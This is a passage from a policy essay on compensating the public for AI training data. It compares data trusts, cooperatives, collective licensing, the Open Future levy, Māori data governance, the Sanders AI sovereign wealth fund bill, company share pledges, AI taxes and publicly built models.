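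That second option explains the interest in private user data, but compulsory transfer is the worst part of the proposal. Chan and colleagues argue that public control of this data is better than unaccountable private control. But a single store of a whole country's emails would be very attractive to intelligence agencies and criminals. The paper describes a government pressing the trust to release data for an intelligence model despite the privacy risks. It suggests protections such as independence like that of a central bank, income from royalties and strict rules on trustees' conflicts of interest. These would reduce the danger, but the trust could avoid it entirely by not collecting private emails.

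### Data cooperatives

Members of a data cooperative own it and vote on how to run it. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data and choose which research projects may use it, but doesn't pay them for the data. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, collected data from ride-hailing and delivery drivers through an app and sold analysis to public agencies. Drivers benefited mainly because the app showed them what they really earned per hour, information that the platforms had but drivers lacked.

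READ-COOP, an Austrian cooperative, runs Transkribus, an AI program that reads historical handwriting. Its owners include archives, universities and individual researchers, who decide together what to do with any profit. Many of these owners are also customers and transcribe old documents to train the program's models.

These cooperatives have a specific purpose and data that is hard to find elsewhere. A cooperative for ordinary web posts would struggle to fund itself. If 100,000 members each had posts worth 40 cents to a developer, their data would bring in $40,000, less than the salary of one good negotiator. The cooperative could still be worth joining for other reasons, such as privacy or control, but it would need another source of money.

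A vote also does not guarantee that a cooperative represents its members. If only 3 percent of them vote, a few people can choose the terms for everyone. Vincent and colleagues rely heavily on "trusted" intermediaries, but members need ways to check that their trust is justified, such as published accounts and a right to withdraw from future deals. Even a well-run cooperative can harm outsiders, such as the relatives of members who vote to share their genetic data.

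### Collective licensing

Collective licensing avoids millions of separate negotiations over copyrighted work, because one body grants permission on behalf of many people and divides the fees among them. A radio station, for example, buys a licence from a collecting society such as ASCAP instead of finding the author of each song it plays. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering AI companies a licence to train on its members' music.

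Dividing the money is harder for AI than for radio. A station can report that it played a song 40 times, but nobody can reliably measure how much each song in the training data contributed to a model. A collecting society could instead divide fees by sales or broadcasts. That would be cheap and predictable, but it would favour artists who are already successful and miss people who published work for free.

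A voluntary licensing scheme gives developers no permission to use the work of people who haven't joined. Extended collective licensing, which Nordic countries developed, lets a representative society license those people's work too, unless those people opt out. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* (2025) favours this method for AI, partly because it could build on Europe's right to opt out of data mining without a large change in the law.

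Spain's culture ministry proposed extended licensing for AI training in 2024 but withdrew the plan in early 2025 after creators objected. Some feared that collecting societies would license their work without asking them. An illustrator who doesn't know about a licence can't opt out of it, so the scheme's fairness depends on how hard the societies try to contact creators.

A compulsory licence goes further, because owners can't refuse it. Fagan (2026) would allow a standard licence as a fallback only if three conditions hold: the material is valuable for training, its owners would rationally withdraw it if nobody paid them, and voluntary deals fail because bargaining is too costly or difficult. A small local newspaper might qualify because its reporting is useful, it could put up a paywall, and it is too small to be worth a developer's time to negotiate with. News Corp would fail the third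 condition because it can make its own deals. The programmer who answered a forum question in 2012 would probably fail the second, since withdrawing the answer now would achieve little.

The test is a sensible guide to keeping useful material available. It doesn't address whether developers owe anything for work they have already used.

### Open Future's levy

In November 2026, Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, published a detailed version of a compulsory scheme in *Sharing the Value of AI training*. The paper starts from the observation that licensing deals mostly connect the largest developers with the largest copyright owners, which leaves out individual creators and small developers.

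Under Open Future's proposal, any company that sells access to an AI model in the EU would pay into a single European fund if the model was trained on publicly available content, wherever the company was based or the training took place. Each company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from selling that access. Open Future does not propose a figure.

In return, owners would lose the right to opt out of training on publicly available work. They could still keep material behind a paywall or other access control and license it separately. The levy would not cover a chatbot that looks up pages while answering a question, so a newspaper could still charge for that. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* makes a similar case for a levy and argues that owners have more bargaining power over these lookups than over training.

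Research would be exempt, as would developing and releasing open-source models. A university could publish a model without paying, but a company that sold access to the same model would have to pay.

The larger part of the fund would go to creators and copyright owners through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Authors and performers couldn't sign away their right to payment, so publishers couldn't take it from them through standard contracts. A smaller fixed share would go to organisations that look after public knowledge, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. This share develops an idea from *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), which argued for funding the whole supply of public information instead of concentrating on individual creators' rights.

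Suppose companies earn €10 billion a year from AI models in the EU and a 3 percent levy puts €300 million of that into the fund. If two thirds goes to creators and copyright owners, and half of that is reserved for authors and performers, a million of them would receive €100 each on average. The remaining third of the fund, €100 million, would go to libraries and the other public organisations. That could transform a small open knowledge project, but it is only about 1 percent of what German households pay for public broadcasting each year. Lawmakers would therefore have to stop the largest institutions from taking most of it.

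Open Future has yet to decide where to draw the line for open models and how large each share should be. The levy would also be hard to apply to a model built into a search engine or office program, because customers don't pay separately for the AI. A company could reduce its levy by claiming that most of its revenue came from the rest of the product.

### Why Mistral wants a levy

The French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own.

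A developer might prefer a predictable charge to years of lawsuits. In April 2026 the French Senate unanimously passed a bill under which a court would presume that a developer had used a copyrighted work if there was some plausible sign of it, unless the developer proved otherwise. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposed the bill before a National Assembly debate and preferred a tax.

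The levy could take a larger share of Mistral's revenue than of its American rivals'. Suppose a European developer earns 80 percent of its revenue in the EU and an American rival earns 20 percent there. A 3 percent levy on EU revenue would cost the European company 2.4 percent of its worldwide revenue and the American company 0.6 percent. Mistral may still consider that a fair price for protection from lawsuits and access to data it couldn't afford to license piece by piece.

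The blog post *ASCAP for AI* also raises the concern that expensive data favours the largest developers, which is a good objection to a flat fee. If every developer had to pay €5 million before training a model, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up might give up. A percentage of revenue is much easier on a start-up, which would pay nothing until it had sales.

A study for the European Parliament (2025) found that AI companies would pass most of the cost of copyright royalties on to users through higher prices. If a developer passed on all of a 3 percent levy, a €20 subscription would rise to about €20.62. Money would then move from chatbot users to authors, while shareholders lost little. This weakens the claim that a levy would do much to narrow the gap between AI companies and the public. The study still favoured a compulsory licence with a regulated royalty, because it left society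 better off than the alternatives under most of the assumptions tested.

### Brussels, Berlin and New Delhi

The European Commission is considering several of these ideas. Its consultation on copyright ran from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). It covered AI, piracy, performers' payments and scientific research. Open Future notes that the Commission wants both to improve creators' pay and to make copyrighted material easier for AI developers to use. A levy appeals to people who want both, because developers would pay creators without needing their permission.

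Germany has proposed charging AI developers for what their systems produce rather than for training. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wants developers to pay when their systems generate content in the EU, whether or not anyone can recognise a particular work in it. People who sue would then not have to prove that a developer had trained on their work, and it would not matter which country's law applied to the training.

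*EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) describes a plan in which owners who allow unrestricted training would receive royalties through collecting societies, while those who opt out could negotiate for themselves. This would give an illustrator more choice than Open Future's plan. But the payments would apply to AI-generated work that competes with human work, and competition is hard to define. A chatbot that translates a contract may well replace a translator, but one that writes a birthday poem probably doesn't replace a poet, because few people would have hired one.

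Reports differ on how many other countries support new legislation. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) counted 11 in mid-November, and Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, counted 15 a few days later. In early December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that 13 countries wanted to require AI companies to pay creators. Mills expects a draft law in the first half of 2027.

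India's government published a proposal for a mandatory licence in December 2025. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners couldn't refuse. Once a developer began earning money from a model, it would pay a share of revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, objected and asked for an exception that would allow training without payment unless owners opted out.

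Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* criticises the Indian plan because the money would go to registered copyright owners through collecting bodies, with nothing for shared resources such as Wikipedia. Registration could also exclude many individuals, such as poets writing in regional languages, who may never hear about the scheme and don't have staff to register their works as film studios do.

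### Publishers, authors and the open web

Even registered works may earn their authors little, since licence fees go to whoever holds the rights. Rijo (2026) also describes this problem in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

How the money from a levy is divided affects how much writers benefit. Germany's VG Wort, which collects copying fees for writers, used to give publishers a fixed share, often half. In 2016 the country's highest civil court ruled that it could not do so automatically, and publishers had to return money. A later law let publishers share in the fees again but guaranteed authors at least two thirds by default. Open Future's reserved share for authors follows the same principle. Without it, a levy could move money from large AI companies to large media companies and do little for writers.

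Payment could also make the web less open. Under Open Future's plan, an illustrator who wants to keep pictures out of training would have to put them behind a login, where potential clients couldn't see them either. Some owners will do this, so a plan meant to support public knowledge could reduce it. Today's opt-out has faults, but it lets people refuse crawlers while keeping their work open to human readers.

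Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports a levy, separate from copyright, to finance a general fund for open information, but opposes attaching a new right to payment for individual owners. The fund would suit a Wikipedia editor who wants Wikipedia to survive but doesn't want a fee. It would do much less for an illustrator who has lost commissions, unless it also supported artists.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) objects that stricter rules on training data help owners only by giving up some of AI's economic benefits. The policy brief was financed by Meta, which has an interest in this argument as an AI developer. It adds that strict rules may even stop a country from building models that understand its own language and culture, and it therefore defends Europe's opt-out, with a standard format that software can read. The argument is fairly persuasive against requiring permission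 for every work, because a small country's archives may contain millions of works whose owners nobody can find. It is less persuasive against a levy, because developers could still use the archives and would pay only if they made money.

### Māori data and community authority

Some communities want control over their data, which even a generous levy would not give them. Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand with decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked the public to read sentences aloud for a speech recognition project. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own tools and turned down an American company that wanted to buy data.

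Te Hiku refused because its leaders did not want outside companies to take recordings of the Māori language and sell it back to Māori as a service. New Zealand's schools once punished Māori children for speaking the language, and by the 1970s few children were learning it at home. Many Māori have since worked to revive it.

Te Hiku shares data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. An organisation that wants access must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass benefits back to Māori. A developer can't satisfy these conditions just by offering more money. An ordinary open licence would be unsuitable because it would let anyone use the recordings for almost any purpose.

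The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, express similar ideas for Indigenous peoples generally. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, which say scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data) and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share, and CARE adds principles about who should decide whether to share it and who should benefit. For example, a database of traditional medicines could be easy for drug companies to use and still give nothing to the people whose knowledge it contains.

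Māori data governance also covers information that the state holds. In 2023 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust established by tribal leaders, published a model for government agencies that calls for Māori authority over Māori data from collection to use. Its supporters rely partly on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The treaty's Māori text promised chiefs authority over their treasures, which supporters argue include data about Māori. Few other data producers have a comparable legal and political basis for a collective claim.

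A community can control only the data it holds. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours it classified as te reo Māori. Members of Te Hiku's team called this another case of colonisation and asked where the recordings came from and who had given permission. Te Hiku's licence could not stop OpenAI from using recordings that other people had put online.

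Members of a community also disagree with each other. Māori belong to many tribes, and most live in cities, often far from their ancestral lands. A young speaker in Auckland may want every phone to understand te reo Māori as soon as possible, whoever builds the software, while an elder may think the risk of misuse is too great. A guardian that refuses a developer decides for both of them, so it needs a way to hear from both.

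Te Hiku at least offers speakers an alternative. Nvidia, whose hardware and software Te Hiku used, says Te Hiku's own model transcribes te reo Māori with about 92 percent accuracy. Te Hiku could do this because good recordings of the language are rare and it had earned the trust of the people who could make more. An English-language programming forum has neither advantage. Its members have no shared ancestry or treaty, many don't know one another's names, and AI developers copied their answers years ago.

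## Should the public own part of AI companies, or tax them?

The members of a programming forum may never organise, but their governments can tax AI companies or demand shares in them. A government can do this without working out whose data trained a model or what each person's data was worth. It can also pay people whom no licensing scheme would reach, including those who have never posted online.

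### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

A sovereign wealth fund is a collection of investments that a state owns. On 18 June 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate to create one from the shares of AI companies. Each large AI company would pay a tax in newly issued stock until the government held half of the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government. An investor with ten of the original shares would then own 5 percent of the company instead of 10 percent.

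The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company could owe half its shares while losing money. The bill covers AI data centers, the chips and other equipment they use, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work. This would be very hard for a company like Google, which uses the same models in its search engine, email and chatbot.

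Seven commissioners would control the public's shares. The Senate majority leader would propose candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. The president would choose from their lists, with the Senate's consent. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Five seats are reserved for people with backgrounds in labor, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. None is reserved for writers or artists, although their unpaid work is one of the bill's main justifications.

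The commission would vote the shares and elect as many company directors as those votes allowed. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at other shareholders' expense. Sanders said these directors could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

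This would give the public far more influence over AI developers than a data dividend or a copyright levy would. The commission could press a developer to let people refuse to have their data used for training. But the bill doesn't require the commission to do so, and none of the bill's five goals concerns how companies collect data.

### Where the $1,000 comes from

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for 343 million people. But these payments would use up the whole dividend, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

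If a half stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Zuckerman writes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be valued at $1 trillion or more when they go public. Most of the $7 trillion must therefore come from other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers, which are much less directly connected to the public's writing.

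The table shows how the payment changes with the fund's value and the share of that value that companies pay out each year. The second row shows the payment after a fall like Nvidia's in the autumn of 2026.

| What the fund holds | Value | Each person's payment at 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all the companies, at Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $200 |
| The same shares after a 29 percent fall | $5 trillion | $720 | $140 |
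| The same shares after losing half their value | $3.5 trillion | $510 | $100 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic only, at $1 trillion each | $1 trillion | $150 | $30 |

The last column is closer to what large American companies pay, a little over 1 percent of their market value. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash has to come from dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the public its $350 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in the third quarter of 2026. Asked about companies that never become profitable, Sanders said, "We will see what happens", and added that the public would not have paid for the shares (Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*).

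Even a rich fund would not guarantee anyone a cheque. Under the bill, the 5 percent is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote to spend it and decide how much to pay individuals. Alaska's oil fund, one of Sanders's models, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, partly because state legislators also decide how much to distribute.

### Stakes that companies have offered

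Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027. But President Donald Trump also likes the idea of public stakes in AI companies. In June he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out". On 1 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Trump raised idea of US government taking equity stake in Nvidia* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that he had also discussed a stake in Nvidia, though nobody had confirmed a deal.

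OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" earlier in 2026. In July it was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the figure at 1 to 5 percent and described the shares as a donation. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June, he agreed that the public should own shares but would not support a 50 percent stake.

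If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $7. It was also unsettled who would decide how to use the shares. Munis cites reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children.

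Anthropic announced a fund of its own on 18 October 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may, but does not have to, add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion in shares, and if the company's value reached $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7 percent, worth $105 billion.

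A company wholly owned by Anthropic would hold the shares, so the public would have no vote. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to particular groups, and Anthropic gives AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Ekbia and Nardi proposed public benefit corporations as a way to spread wealth. Anthropic is one, but its managers would still decide who benefits.

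| | Sanders bill | OpenAI stake | Anthropic fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of company | 50% | 1% to 5% | 5%, possibly more later |
| Who controls the shares | Seven public commissioners | Undecided | A company that Anthropic owns |
| Who benefits | Americans, as Congress decides | American citizens | Nonprofits, communities and research; no recipients named |
| Binding? | Yes, if it becomes law | No | Needs stockholder approval; additions are optional |
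| Main reason given | AI uses everyone's knowledge | Citizens should share in growth from AI | Anthropic's public mission and AI's effects on workers |
| Latest reported position | Introduced in June 2026 | Early talks in July 2026 | Awaiting approval in October 2026 |

The reason for the payments matters because a company can choose the amount and recipients of a gift, but not of a debt. OpenAI and Anthropic present their plans as ways to share the benefits of AI, not as payment for training data. An illustrator whose work was used for training therefore has no more claim on either fund than anyone else.

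The British Labour MP Liam Byrne made a broader case for a sovereign wealth fund in his book *The Inequality of Wealth* (2024). He pointed to the gap between people who own assets and people who don't, and wanted the fund to help give citizens some capital of their own. That argument applies whether or not AI companies used anyone's data. Britain's existing National Wealth Fund invests in infrastructure and industry and pays citizens no dividend.

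### From the world's knowledge to one country's dividend

Sanders's case for the bill relies on the common-inheritance argument, and the bill's findings conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity". But the bill would pay only people in the United States. If the fund shared $350 billion equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would get about $42 a year.

A supporter could reply that Congress is the only legislature able to make these companies hand over half their shares. This is a good reason for Congress to collect the money, but not for Americans to keep all of it. A Kenyan programmer whose forum answers trained the same models would get nothing. Norway's oil fund avoids this problem because the oil was in Norwegian waters. Countries outside the United States could tax AI companies' local earnings, as the European levy would, but a poor country would raise little because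 few of its people can afford subscriptions.

Better reasons for a national fund are that American taxpayers paid for much of the early research behind computing and the internet, and that American workers will bear some of the costs if AI replaces them. These arguments justify taxing AI companies for Americans' benefit without any claim about training data. But they apply equally to other industries that used public research, so they don't justify singling out AI developers the way Sanders wants to.

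### Property, investment and relocation

The bill would take half of every shareholder's stake without compensation. Some shareholders are billionaires, but others are employees or people saving for a pension. All taxes take property, and Sanders says these companies took other people's work first, but that doesn't explain why the share should be 50 percent instead of 10 or 80. The label "excise tax", which normally means a tax on an activity, may also face a challenge in court, because the US Constitution makes it very hard for Congress to tax property directly.

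The American Action Forum expects less innovation if the government joins company boards. The tax could also discourage investment more directly. Sanders calls it a one-time tax, but the government would receive matching shares whenever a company issued new ones, including those for employees. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has paid the tax, so the fund and private shareholders each own $100 billion. It then sells $10 billion in new shares to build a data center. The company is now worth $210 billion, and the fund owns half, or $105 billion, though it contributed none of the new money. The fund's $5 billion gain comes from the existing private shareholders, who would probably prefer the company to borrow the money or not build at all.

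Owners of smaller companies would have a reason to stop their companies from growing, because they would keep all their shares at $199 million in AI sales but lose half at $201 million. A tax that rose gradually with company size would avoid this.

Supporters can answer that half of an enormous gain may still attract investors, and the American Action Forum doesn't estimate how much investment would be lost. Some supporters would also welcome a slowdown. Sanders says Americans need "the ability to slow it down". But a fund that slows the companies down will probably pay smaller dividends.

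An existing company could not easily escape the bill by moving abroad. The bill would still treat it as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new foreign parent, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and it kept significant business there. The bill makes an exception for a group with substantial business in its new home country. The rules also can't stop a founder who expects to lose half the shares from starting the next AI company in London or Singapore.

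### A state that profits from the companies it regulates

If the government owned half of an AI developer, a safety regulator's decision to delay a new model for six months would reduce the government's own income, and voters expecting a cheque might object. The technology writer Ethan Zuckerman warns that a public fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same conflict over OpenAI's smaller offer. Hamilton Nolan objects to giving citizens a financial interest in AI companies for a similar reason.

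Governments already profit from the industries they regulate by taxing them, but a tax on the whole industry gives officials less reason to favour one company than a stake in that company would. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of its competitors would gain if public contracts went to OpenAI. Sanders's fund would own half of every large AI company, which removes that temptation. But the American Action Forum argues that directors with the same instructions could lead competitors to act alike. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but this would be difficult to enforce.

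Norway reduces the conflict by investing its fund in small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. According to Zuckerman, the fund holds over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian, compared with Sanders's estimate of about $20,000 per American. An American fund could copy Norway by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in other companies. This would make its income safer, but the fund would give up the votes that Sanders considers essential.

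Sanders has tried to limit the dangers. The commission would publish its votes at least every quarter, commissioners could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving, and the fund could not bail out a failing AI company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline should say "a year", objects that the bill creates an entirely new regulatory regime. It does, as Sanders would probably agree. The objection is strongest against the bill's combination of regulation and ownership, since Congress could create a safety regulator that owned no shares.

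### Taxing AI companies instead

A tax could raise the same money without putting anyone on a company's board. Suppose a company makes $100 in profit. It pays $21 in federal corporate tax and distributes the other $79, half of which, $39.50, would go to Sanders's fund. The government would receive $60.50, the same as from a 60.5 percent profit tax. Shares also give the public votes and rise in value before profits arrive, but a fund that pays people only from dividends can't pay out that increase in value.

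In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI, which are to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for regulators. The first two aims can conflict. If a tax on water use succeeds in getting data centers to stop using drinking water, it no longer raises money for the people nearby. The table shows some options and a difficulty with each.

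| Tax | What the government measures | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | A company's profit | Developers that make losses pay nothing |
| Rent tax | Profit above a normal return on investment | A normal return is hard to define for a risky business |
| Consumption tax | Sales of AI services | Customers may pay most of it through higher prices |
| Excise tax | An activity, such as using electricity | Companies can move the activity elsewhere |
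| Automation tax | Work that AI has taken over from people | It is hard to prove why a job disappeared |

The rent tax fits the complaint about the digital commons best. If a developer invested $100 billion and a normal return was 8 percent, the tax would exempt its first $8 billion of profit each year. If the developer made $20 billion, the government would tax the other $12 billion. That $12 billion may partly reflect the developer's free use of other people's work, but it may also reflect good engineering or a lack of competition, and the tax would be the same in each case.

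Electricity is much easier to measure. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. In Ohio, a utility told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centers. Money from an electricity tax could compensate those households. Such a tax has little to do with writers and artists, because training a model uses the same amount of electricity whether the books are licensed or pirated.

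Faivre and Cen point out that a tax could help creators before anyone settles whether training is fair use. For example, it could pay for retraining illustrators without anyone having to prove that a developer copied a particular picture. But they doubt that taxes are a good remedy for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A developer could pay the tax and keep using someone's private messages, so a ban or a right to sue would protect that person better.

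Taxes also have a procedural advantage in the Senate. Budget reconciliation allows tax legislation to pass with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. A tax might qualify, but Sanders's rules about company boards and breaking up businesses probably would not.

Like a data dividend, a tax on AI developers' present income would give each person very little. At Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter rate of revenue, a 5 percent tax would raise $5.4 billion a year, or about $16 per American, so the government might do better to spend it on people who had lost work to AI. Roll Call reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on relevant companies could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduced demand for workers. Profits would probably be much higher then, so there would be more to tax.

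### What the public supports

Polls on basic income give some idea of what Americans think of sharing AI wealth. In late 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked whether people supported a universal basic income to help Americans who lose their jobs because of advances in AI. Forty-eight percent supported it and 52 percent opposed it. About four in five supporters wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

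Pew Research Center asked a different question in 2020, about whether the federal government should give all adult citizens around $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked. The question did not mention AI. Forty-five percent of respondents were in favour. Both polls are old, and neither covered company shares or training data. More people would probably say yes to a question about a $1,000 cheque from AI companies than to one about the government owning half of those companies, though Sanders's bill proposes both. A fair question would include both proposals and the fact that the payment depends on profits.

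### Publicly built models

A government could also build AI and let the public use it. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published details of the data and methods. They also left out pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where older copies were available.

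A public model avoids some of the problems with a national dividend. A teacher in Kenya can use Apertus, a Swiss public model, so people outside Switzerland get something back for the knowledge they contributed. Nobody has to put a price on their data or wait for a company to make a profit. Public developers can also adopt rules that a private developer might reject as too expensive, such as disclosing their sources and respecting people's refusal to have their data used.

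The main difficulty is cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token. By that rule, the larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the 10^25 threshold in Sanders's bill. Leading private models are more capable, and a government would have to keep paying for new chips and engineers to match them. It might do better to build models for needs that companies neglect, such as small languages or public services.

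People who use a public model depend on whoever pays to run it, and a government could cut the funding or use the model for propaganda. Publishing the model gives people some protection against both, because they can inspect it and keep their own copies. Publishing does much less for people whose income is at risk. A free public image generator would be one more competitor for an illustrator who has lost commissions.
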